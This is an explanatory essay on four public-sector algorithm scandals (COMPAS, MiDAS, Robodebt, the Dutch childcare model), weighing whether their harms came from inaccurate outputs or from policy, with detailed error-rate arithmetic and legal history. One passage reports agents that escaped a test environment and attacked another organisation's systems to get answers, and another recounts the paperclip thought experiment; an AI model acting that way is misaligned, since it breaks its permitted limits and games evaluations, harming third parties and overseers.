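# Public-sector algorithm scandals and whether AI harm comes from failure

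## The four scandals and what counts as failure

Governments use computer systems to help decide who stays in jail before trial, who receives benefits and who has to pay money back. Four such systems became public scandals in the 2010s and after: COMPAS in US courts, MiDAS in Michigan, Robodebt in Australia, and the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite them as proof of what the technology does to people. Some people blame the harm on systems that produced wrong answers, and others blame the policies those systems served. This disagreement is part of a larger argument over whether to fear AI that fails or AI that succeeds.

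### The four systems, and whether they are AI

COMPAS is a risk score that the company Northpointe, now Equivant, developed for US courts and prisons. It rates how likely a defendant is to offend again on a scale from 1 to 10, and judges in several states have consulted it on bail and sentencing. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson's study of prediction in criminal justice, starts from that report.

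Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment benefit claims. For about two years it used auto-adjudication, in which a computer issued the official decision without staff review. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of false fraud flags at over 20,000. One of them drove Brian Russell, a father of two, into bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

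Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019. The program compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records, spread yearly income evenly over fortnights, and generated debt notices from the difference. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) reports that the government unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Moynihan's *Robodebt* explains that people who failed to respond after several notices lost the chance to contest the debt. The government then took any tax refund they were due and sent the remaining debt to private debt collectors.

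In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a risk classification model that scored childcare benefit applications and selected which ones staff would check. Nationality was one of its risk factors. The authority demanded large repayments from tens of thousands of parents, often over small faults in their paperwork. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

COMPAS and the Dutch model are statistical. Developers fitted them to records of earlier cases to estimate how likely an outcome is for somebody new. MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules that people wrote and computers carried out, so some people deny that they belong in a discussion of AI. Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, said in a statement from the centre (2023) that there was "no AI used at all" in Robodebt, only human decisions that automation applied at scale.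 The distinction is real, although an AI researcher has a professional reason to want it. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that algorithms that learn from data behave far less predictably than those that people program by hand, and tend to pick up whatever biases the data contain.

Others use the term "AI" more loosely. A University of Wollongong article mentions the "artificial intelligence (AI) algorithm behind Robodebt". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, has an entry for the scheme that includes ABC's *Robodebt removed humans from Human Services, and the Government is facing the consequences* (2020). Raji and colleagues include a case if somebody claimed the technology was AI, machine learning or data-driven, so a system can qualify because of how it was marketed.

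Under a strict definition, COMPAS doesn't look much like current AI either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that tools for predicting crime mostly rest on regression, a statistical technique decades old. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which opposes their wider view, agrees on this point and describes the same tools as "linear predictors" and a relic of the 2010s debate. Whether a system is labelled AI matters little for finding out what caused the harm, but it matters more for deciding what the cases show about other systems. Robodebt did not learn from data, so it is no evidence about what happens when a machine learns the wrong lesson, but it is good evidence about what an agency will do with automated findings.

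### The argument that AI harms by not working

Raji and colleagues make the fullest case for putting failure at the centre. Their argument rests on three premises, the first of which is that deployed AI systems often do not work. New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition even though its pilot had a reported error rate of 100 per cent. Idaho set limits on Medicaid help for disabled people using a formula whose developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and nonsensical data.

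The paper's next premise is that the critics wrongly assume the technology works. It cites a review that found few AI ethics guidelines considered the possibility that AI might not work as advertised. Fairness researchers make a similar assumption when they propose trading some accuracy for fairness, which presupposes that the unadjusted model was accurate. The paper acknowledges exceptions, including US guidance on medical devices and the draft EU AI Act.

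That leads them to the fear of AI that works too well. People who worry that a machine will competently pursue the wrong objective assume that industry can get machines to pursue any stated objective. For AI to pose that danger, they write, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all", so they advise checking that first. Society has to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a product that works. A product that doesn't work should not be on sale, and existing law on consumer protection, defective products and due process already offers ways to act.

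Their taxonomy sorts failures into four groups. Impossible tasks are those no system can do, such as reading criminality from a face. Engineering failures include bad design, bad implementation and missing safety features. Post-deployment failures appear when a system is used in conditions or for purposes its makers did not plan for. Communication failures are false or inflated claims about what a product can do.

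Raji and colleagues drew the cases behind the taxonomy from a repository of AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals help to compile. They kept 283 of more than 800 entries, and those they kept date from 2012 to 2021. An entry had to involve technology presented as AI or data-driven, and the reported harm had to be "due to a failure of the technology". This is a sensible way to study kinds of failure, but it cannot show what share of AI harm comes from failure, because they removed the other harms before counting. Dividing 283 by 800 does not give that share either, because some entries were dropped for not being AI and a list of controversies is not a random sample of deployed systems.

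*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, has the same limit. It analysed 774 AI cases, of which 261 involved harm and the rest were widely used applications and industry case studies. It traced harm to a gap between the performance a task requires and what a model can achieve. But it had excluded deliberate misuse and looked for cases where that gap caused harm.

The claim about AI's abilities also dates from 2022, when Raji and colleagues thought it uncontroversial that AI beyond human control was far off. By late 2026 general-purpose models carry out long programming jobs on their own, and Liming Zhu, in CSIRO's *AI Alignment*, describes agents that broke out of a test environment and attacked another organisation's systems in search of the answers. People can no longer dismiss worries about capable AI by saying that AI does not work. The claim about products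 in everyday use has held up better, because progress at the frontier does not fix a benefits office that is still running a bad rule from 2013.

### The argument that AI harms by working

There is also a problem with the third premise that has nothing to do with dates. "Works" can mean that a system carries out its instructions effectively, or that it serves the purpose people had in mind. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, fear a system that works only in the narrower sense. Give a capable system a badly chosen goal and it does harm by succeeding. Making it more effective would then make things worse. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* retells the classic thought experiment, in which an AI with orders to make a million paper clips goes on recounting them until it has turned the solar system into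 counting equipment. No part of it malfunctions. (The same article adds that today's systems do not fit this picture well.)

Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss, but they define misalignment as alignment researchers do. Unlike a system that has an accident, a misaligned system "works as designed or commanded", but the design or command did not match what people intended. They disagree with alignment researchers about how likely a catastrophe is.

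Brian Christian, a science writer, linked risk scores such as COMPAS to AI safety. *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) groups bail and parole algorithms with existential risk, as systems that "will not, in the end, do what we want". In episode *#92* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian said that work on fairness and work on AI safety were "kind of the same project", from parole classifiers with six parameters to language models with 100 billion. About half the people Christian had tried this idea on disagreed. In Australia, a July 2023 opinion piece in Crikey called Robodebt an example of "what can go wrong when AI ambitions are misaligned".

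Robodebt supports only part of the fear about AI. It is good evidence that a simple program can do widespread damage by carrying out a bad instruction. But it did not invent its own methods, deceive its operators or resist when they stopped it, and it kept running because officials chose to continue it. Alignment researchers worry most about a system that finds methods nobody had imagined, which a fixed rule cannot do.

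Robodebt is evidence against one of the sceptics' arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that takes commands too literally to fail in less critical settings long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. The Australian government piloted Robodebt in 2015 and then expanded it nationwide, using a method that the Royal Commission called "patently unreliable" in its preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Organisations do not always test first, or do not always act on the results. AI Futures Project makes the related point that the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful, will determine how fast AI spreads.

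This dispute is separate from the one over present and future harm, though people often confuse them. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), Alex Hanna and Emily Bender contrast real present harms with imaginary future ones. Yet several of the harms they list, such as surveillance and deepfake pornography, come from technology that does what its users want. The political communication scholar David Karpf distinguishes more clearly between technology that works as intended at a larger scale and technology that breaks down, and calls objections to each "fundamentally different criticisms". He puts welfare automation in the second group because the data and the inferences were bad.

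Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project have since set out where they agree in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025). *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that events have already proved some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions wrong.

### Three senses of failure, two questions

Much of the disagreement comes from using "failure" to mean different things. In a prediction error, a statistical model's forecast about a person turns out wrong, as when a defendant it rated dangerous never offends again. In a rule error, a program carries out its instructions correctly, but the instructions don't measure what the law specifies. Testing the code against its specification can reveal a bug, where the program departs from its instructions, but not a rule error. Harm from policy comes from what the agency does with an output, whether or not the output is correct.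 It depends on whether anyone checks the output, who has to prove what, and how much the person must pay.

One case can involve more than one kind of failure, so naming the kind does not settle what caused the harm. Two questions are more useful for finding the cause. The accuracy question is whether the harm would have remained if the system's outputs had been correct and the policy unchanged. The policy question is whether it would have remained with the same outputs but different rules on checking, proof and penalties.

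| Harm remains with correct outputs? | Harm remains under different rules? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Both were causes, and the harm needed the two together |
| No | Yes | The wrong output was a cause, and the change of rules would not have helped |
| Yes | No | The policy was a cause, and better outputs would not have helped |
| Yes | Yes | Each was enough without the other, or the cause lies elsewhere |

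An example that Raji and colleagues discuss illustrates the top row. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sent a substitute to sit their English exam. It classed 58 per cent of 58,459 UK tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without expert advice on the evidence. Experts later estimated the error rate at anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent. If an honest student lost a visa over an "invalid" result, a correct result would have prevented the loss, and the Home Office would very probably have prevented it by examining the recording before acting. The wrong result and the failure to check were both causes. No further fact could show which one "really" cost the student the visa, because neither would have done so without the other. Nor can the harm be divided into percentages, since removing either cause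 would have removed all of it. Blame is different, and an official who chose not to check may well deserve more of it than an engineer who made a mistake.

An agency could prevent all harm from a system's outputs by ignoring them, so the policy question is informative only when applied to a specific change, such as requiring staff to verify each finding or placing the burden of proof on the agency.

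The answers also point towards different remedies. If wrong outputs were a cause, the law on defective products that Raji and colleagues recommend could apply. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people fought back against AI systems. They advise challengers to attack the policy by arguing from procedural rights, as well as arguing on technical grounds. Even that may not be enough. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms after Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons for such schemes.

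### When a rule is also a policy

Both questions depend on the assumption that one can change the outputs without changing the policy. This is easy to imagine with a statistical model, where a perfect forecast could replace the real one while the judge or the tax office carried on as before. It is much harder with a fixed rule. Robodebt's instruction to treat averaged income as proof of a debt was both a line of code and a decision about how much evidence the state needs before it demands money, so neither the code nor the standard of proof could be changed without changing the other.

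This is why people can give opposite accounts of the same scheme, even when they are describing the same rule. *A failure of artificial intelligence* (Graycar and Masters, 2021) quotes van den Hengel's view that the problem was "the policy, not the technology", and the policy scholar Peter Whiteford's view that the scheme was intentional and did not result from mistakes in design. AIhub's headline refers to a "flawed algorithm", and its article traces the flaw to a political culture that cast the responsible minister as a "welfare cop".

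The questions become usable if "output" means what the system concludes about a person, such as that she owes a certain sum, and "policy" means the rules on checking, proof and penalties. The output is judged against the facts that matter under the law. One can then ask whether a correct sum would have spared her, and separately whether a caseworker's check would have. This convention cannot classify every line of code as either output or policy.

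Statistical systems have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Somebody has to choose what the model predicts and how high a score must be before an official acts on it, and those choices determine who is harmed by its mistakes. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which names COMPAS as an example, argues that using machine learning to predict individuals' futures raises normative problems serious enough to make such systems "fail on their own terms". Raji and colleagues call such design choices normative, yet their taxonomy lists them under engineering. It also counts the lack of a working appeals process in a benefits system as a missing safety feature. An appeals process is clearly a policy, so under the definitions used here, part of the harm they attribute to failed technology would be harm from policy.

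## COMPAS and the dispute over prediction errors

### What the score predicts and who uses it

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Northpointe developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in the late 1990s to help corrections staff plan and manage cases, not for sentencing. Courts have since used such risk scores for other purposes. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that began the dispute, reports that they inform decisions at every stage of criminal justice, starting with the amount of a bond. Of the 60,789 COMPAS scores used in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), 68 per cent came from pretrial agencies and 31 per cent from probation.

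Most of the public evidence comes from Broward County, Florida. Defendants there answer a questionnaire soon after arriving at the jail, and the software produces separate scores for reoffending, violence and failure to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses them mainly to help decide whether to hold a defendant until trial.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defend the COMPAS score, but they point out in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that Northpointe developed the reoffending scale on, and for, people under supervision after their cases had ended. This casts doubt on whether it should be used on defendants awaiting trial. Raji and colleagues would call that use a post-deployment failure, but the county chose to use the scale that way.

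### Two ways of counting the errors

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters matched them to court records by name and date of birth. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The main comparison covered 7,214 people and treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

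COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest as higher risk, a false positive rate of 44.85 per cent. The rate for white defendants was 23.45 per cent (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS had given low scores to 27.99 per cent of Black defendants and 47.72 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica also compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

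Northpointe answered that these were the wrong statistics. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company says its scales are equally accurate for both groups in two senses. The first is discriminating power, meaning that when one person reoffends and another does not, the score ranks the two correctly about as often among Black defendants as among white ones. The second is predictive parity, meaning that flagged people reoffend equally often in each group. Northpointe attributed the unequal error rates to base rates, because a larger share of the Black defendants were arrested again. It called ProPublica's error figures of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge at a bail hearing knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so an error rate calculated only among people who did not reoffend cannot guide the decision.

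Flores and colleagues, who had no stake in the product and said they were not endorsing it, reached much the same result from ProPublica's data. Among low scorers, 29 per cent of white and 35 per cent of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53 and 56 per cent for medium scores, and 73 and 75 per cent for high scores. Flores and colleagues also objected to counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending. When they counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

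ProPublica accepted in reply that about 60 per cent of the people rated higher risk had reoffended in both groups. It stood by its finding because a defendant's interest differs from a judge's, since a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of being rated higher risk anyway. ProPublica confused this chance with the error rate among people rated higher risk when it wrote that 45 per cent of Black "higher risk defendants" were misclassified. The 45 per cent figure is the share of Black defendants without a new arrest who had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants had no new arrest.

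### Why both sets of figures can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two kinds of percentage are tied together by simple arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in both groups.

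The formula follows from counting people. The score flags a fraction (1 − FNR) of the reoffenders, and for each reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who will not reoffend. Multiplying these two terms gives the number of false positives per reoffender. Multiplying again by p/(1 − p), the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender, gives the number of false positives per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate.

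Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 51 and 39 per cent, as in ProPublica's data. In the first group, 510 people reoffend and the score correctly flags 306 of them. Because only 60 per cent of flags are correct, the score must flag 510 people in total, including 204 of the 490 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore about 42 per cent. In the second group, the score correctly flags 234 of the 390 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 156 of the 610 who do not, a false positive rate of about 26 per cent. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

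One could make the false positive rates equal while keeping PPV at 0.6, but the false negative rates would then be unequal. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 26 per cent, the score would have to miss about 63 per cent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40 per cent in the second group.

The conflict disappears with perfect prediction. If PPV is 1, the middle fraction is zero and the score wrongly flags nobody in either group, whatever the base rates. A very good but imperfect score narrows the gap: a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 would give false positive rates of about 10 and 6 per cent. The conflict therefore comes from limited accuracy combined with unequal base rates. A perfect score would still flag 51 per cent of one group and 39 per cent of the other.

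This proof does not fully clear COMPAS, because it shows that some imbalance was unavoidable but not that the imbalance had to be this large. The real gap was 21 percentage points, compared with 16 in the example. The choice of inputs also affects the gap. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, used Broward data to show that adding facts about a defendant's neighbourhood barely improves prediction but substantially widens the racial gap in false positives. Plecko and Bareinboim, in *COMPAS Analysis*, found that the racial gap in scores had different causes from the racial gap in actual reoffending, and concluded that this difference points to discrimination.

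Another dispute is whether equal false positive rates are desirable. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that they do not measure fairness, which would mean there was never a trade-off to make. Even if Long is right, a false positive may still mean that someone who posed no danger spends weeks in jail.

### How inaccurate COMPAS was

COMPAS classified about 65 per cent of the Broward defendants correctly. Its violence score did worse. By ProPublica's count, only 20 per cent of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent offence.

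Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. Each of 400 participants recruited online read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed whether the person would reoffend within two years. Their average accuracy was 62 per cent. When the researchers pooled the answers, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions also reached 67 per cent.

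*Official Response to Science Advances*, from equivant (formerly Northpointe), disputed some of the study's facts. The study described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but the company said that the risk score uses six and that most of the others assess a person's needs. The company also suspected that the researchers had built and tested their two-fact formula on the same data, which would overstate its accuracy. It took the formula's near-tie with COMPAS as confirmation that COMPAS performs well. But the near-tie also weakens the case for buying COMPAS, since a court could apply a two-fact formula for free.

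A stronger objection is that the lay participants had advantages judges lack. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, notes that participants saw only facts known to predict reoffending, learned after each answer whether they had been right, and could earn a five-dollar bonus for accuracy. Judges work with much messier files and seldom find out whether a defendant reoffended.

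Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reproduced the original result under the original conditions, with people scoring 64 per cent and COMPAS 65. When the task was to predict violent arrests, which only 11 per cent of the defendants had, COMPAS scored 89 per cent, while people scored 83 with feedback and 60 without. Predicting "no violent arrest" for everybody would also score 89 per cent, so Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and software ranked defendants by risk. People without feedback did worse on that measure too. COMPAS probably predicts better than an unaided judge, but it does not predict well. Farid told GCN (2018) that the trouble was a limit on how accurately recidivism can be predicted, not a lack of sophistication in the software.

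ProPublica's data also contained a mistake that both sides missed. Among people scored less than two years before the data ended, ProPublica rightly dropped those without a new arrest but wrongly kept those with one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found 998 of these extra reoffenders. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

| Percentages | Black, ProPublica | Black, corrected | White, ProPublica | White, corrected |
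|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51 | 43 | 39 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 45 | 45 | 23 | 23 |
| False negative rate | 28 | 28 | 48 | 49 |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63 | 55 | 59 | 49 |

The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest and Barenstein removed none of those, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. The correction weakens Northpointe's case more, since roughly half of all flags are wrong in the corrected data. ProPublica's secondary claim that COMPAS underestimated reoffending by white defendants no longer holds either. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica said that COMPAS flagged 35 per cent of white defendants when 39 per cent reoffended, but Barenstein's corrected rates imply that it flagged about 32 per cent when 30 per cent reoffended. For Black defendants, the share flagged exceeds the share who reoffended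 by more than before, at about 57 per cent against 43 per cent.

### Rearrest as a stand-in for crime

All these figures count arrests. A person with a higher score who commits a burglary and is not caught appears in the data as a false positive, and one whom the police arrest by mistake appears as a correct prediction. For people with low scores, the uncaught burglar appears as a correct prediction and the mistaken arrest as a false negative. If such mistakes were equally common in both groups, they would make the comparison less precise without biasing it, but there is good reason to think their rates differ. Dressel and Farid noted that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences.

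If half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80 per cent of the offenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other, the recorded base rates will be 40 and 30 per cent. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would flag more of the first group, satisfy predictive parity, and pass every test that Northpointe proposed. It would also wrongly rate the first group as more dangerous. Flores and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that racial differences in rearrest describe "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system". The Broward data cannot show how much of the difference comes from each.

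Policing affects the inputs to a risk score as well as the outcome it predicts. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two groups reoffend at the same 3 per cent rate, but heavier policing of one group has left more of its members who will not reoffend with risk factors on their records. The same score is right about more than half of the people it flags in the lightly policed group, but only 11 per cent of those it flags in the heavily policed group. This is not a finding about Broward, but the gap can arise without any bias in the software.

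Other recent reanalyses have the same limit. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) followed 8,690 Broward defendants and found no short-term racial difference in how soon they were rearrested once it controlled for their risk scores. That supports Northpointe as far as arrests go. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) asks whether such models measure anything beyond youth, and warns that valid measures of actual offending are notoriously hard to obtain. The question about youth is reasonable because age was the strongest predictor of a higher score in ProPublica's analysis, where defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get one as middle-aged defendants with similar records.

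### What the scores did to defendants

ProPublica compared scores with later arrests but did not measure whether the scores changed who stayed in jail or for how long. The 805 Black defendants it counted as wrongly scored were therefore not necessarily wrongly detained. Judges may have released many of them, and might have held others even without a score.

Chouldechova shows how wrong scores would lead to unequal punishment if judges followed them. Suppose defendants with low scores get the minimum penalty and those with higher scores get the maximum. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is then the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a higher score meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants who will not reoffend would serve about six days more on average than their white counterparts. If a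 higher score brought no extra penalty, the difference would be zero, even with the same wrong scores.

Real judges fall between these extremes. Barenstein cites work by the economist Bo Cowgill, on the same Broward data, that found a noticeable effect on bail at the points where a score passes from one risk category to the next. (Barenstein was not sure whether Cowgill had corrected the data error.) The most direct evidence on sentencing is in a paper by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* compared more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. Low scorers became much less likely to be confined than similar people had been before, and high scorers much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. Other changes in the courts over the same period could have affected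 these results, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment would give. If they are right, COMPAS reduced confinement overall but made it less equal, and people's views of the system will depend on which of these effects matters more to them.

How officials present a score also matters. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, the recommendations given to judges for bail decisions changed while the underlying predictions stayed the same, and this altered what judges did. But telling judges to use their own discretion does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

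### The accuracy and policy questions

The answers depend on which harm one means. A defendant might stay in jail because of a high score when he would not have been arrested again if released. A correct forecast would have prevented that detention, so the prediction error was a cause. A different policy would also have prevented it, such as one that responds to a high score with drug treatment or help getting to court instead of jail. Mayson recommends this kind of change in how the system responds to risk. Both the error and the policy were necessary for this harm.

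Correct forecasts would reduce the gap in detention between Black and white defendants but not end it. Based on the corrected Broward figures, courts that jailed everyone with a higher score would detain about 57 per cent of Black defendants and 32 per cent of white defendants. With perfect forecasts of arrest, they would detain 43 and 30 per cent, which would roughly halve the gap. The rest would come from the decision to jail people because they are predicted to be arrested, and from whatever makes arrests unequal.

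Some of the people in that 43 and 30 per cent would be jailed over something minor. Northpointe's practitioner guide defines the predicted event as any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, and ProPublica's original article listed driving with an expired licence among the offences that counted.

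## MiDAS, Robodebt and the averaging of income

MiDAS and Robodebt, unlike COMPAS, checked what people had told a benefits agency against the wages employers had reported. Both used income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings for a long period evenly over its weeks or fortnights, regardless of when the person earned them.

### How averaging turns correct reports into a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She truthfully reports zero income for each benefit fortnight, and her employer truthfully reports A$26,000 to the tax office for the year. Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and puts A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The program then recalculates her benefit as if she had hidden A$13,000 and treats the difference as a debt. The arithmetic is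 right, but Australian law tests income fortnight by fortnight, and a yearly total doesn't show when she earned the money.

Averaging can also err in a claimant's favour. If a claimant secretly earned A$2,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits and nothing in the other 13 fortnights of the year, averaging would detect only half of the income she hid. The method is reliable only for people with steady pay. *Debt by design* (Whiteford 2021) reports that pay varied between pay periods for about a quarter of Australian employees in 2018, and for 51 per cent of casual employees. The benefit rules had long encouraged recipients to take such work.

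Michigan's unemployment agency averaged claimants' wages over a quarter. Someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter and then claimed benefits would appear to have worked and hidden their wages in the other seven. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had recommended averaging to the agency for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

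### From a flag to a penalty in Michigan

MiDAS followed logic trees, chains of if-then rules that the agency wrote and a software company coded, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

When MiDAS found a mismatch in the records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen email and 14 if they used the post. MiDAS treated a missing reply as intentional fraud. It treated certain multiple-choice answers the same way, even when the claimant also said that any false information was unintentional, because it had no means of assessing intent. It then issued notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the state could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

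Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account the following May, and she did not answer it. A year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted emails from the agency and left its letters unread because she was no longer claiming benefits.

The forms made such mistakes more likely. The questionnaire did not warn claimants that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud, although CSG had recommended making this clear. Two different notices had the same title and form number. They explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. CSG had also advised that an examiner should review each decision, and the agency automated the decisions anyway. (CSG was not always on the claimants' side.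 It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff avoided fraud findings because they seemed too harsh.)

Some of the false accusations came from lost or unreadable records rather than averaging. When the agency moved its records from a 30-year-old mainframe, some arrived corrupted or not at all, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which reprints a Detroit Free Press investigation. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly reported quitting his job, but MiDAS accused him of fraud. A judge threw out the finding in April 2014 and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. The program also could not read faxed forms that went into a separate filing system. The agency would neither confirm nor deny a problem importing data, but judges were pointing out such faults more than a year before the agency stopped auto-adjudication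 in August 2015.

### What the two reviews found

The state first reviewed more than 20,000 cases that MiDAS had decided without staff involvement. About 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. A second review covered about 28,000 cases in which staff had some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives results for the first 14,454 of them. The agency upheld 7,582 findings and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent.

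Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of the others, but the two sets were not comparable. Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, so those that reached a person may have been different from the start. Staff also applied the same logic trees as the software, and their involvement could be slight. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, but the records attributed each step to an automatic batch process, which completed the steps within seconds, late in the evening or after midnight.

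The reversals establish that the agency accused thousands of people of fraud without adequate proof, but a reversal does not prove that the claim was right. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed as proof that somebody had worked while claiming. The agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which it often had difficulty getting. Some of these claimants may therefore have worked in weeks for which they took benefits. In another 15 per cent of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which it could have tried to do before making the accusation.

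Penalties and interest went into a state fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million by the time of the first review. Michigan later agreed to suspend collections under the automated system, and it banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Bridge Michigan reports that the state paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action.

Claimants did less well in the separate case brought by Cahoo and others. In a 2023 ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court gave two agency supervisors immunity. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier ruling clearly prohibited that procedure. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

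### How Robodebt reversed the burden of proof

Australia had compared benefit and tax records for years before Robodebt. The comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked most serious, according to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017). Staff could require employers to hand over pay records. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services stopped asking employers and left recipients to find the evidence. The department expected to open about 783,000 cases in 2016–17.

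Recipients had 21 days to respond. Henman's *The computer says 'DEBT'* points out that they might need payslips from six years earlier, although the department had told people to keep them for only six months. If recipients did not reply, or left gaps, the program filled in averages. At first it also automatically added a 10 per cent recovery fee when someone did not reply. The debt letters did not explain the calculation, and managers told staff not to intervene even when they suspected that a debt was wrong. In practice recipients had to disprove the debts, although Australian law requires the government to prove that a debt exists.

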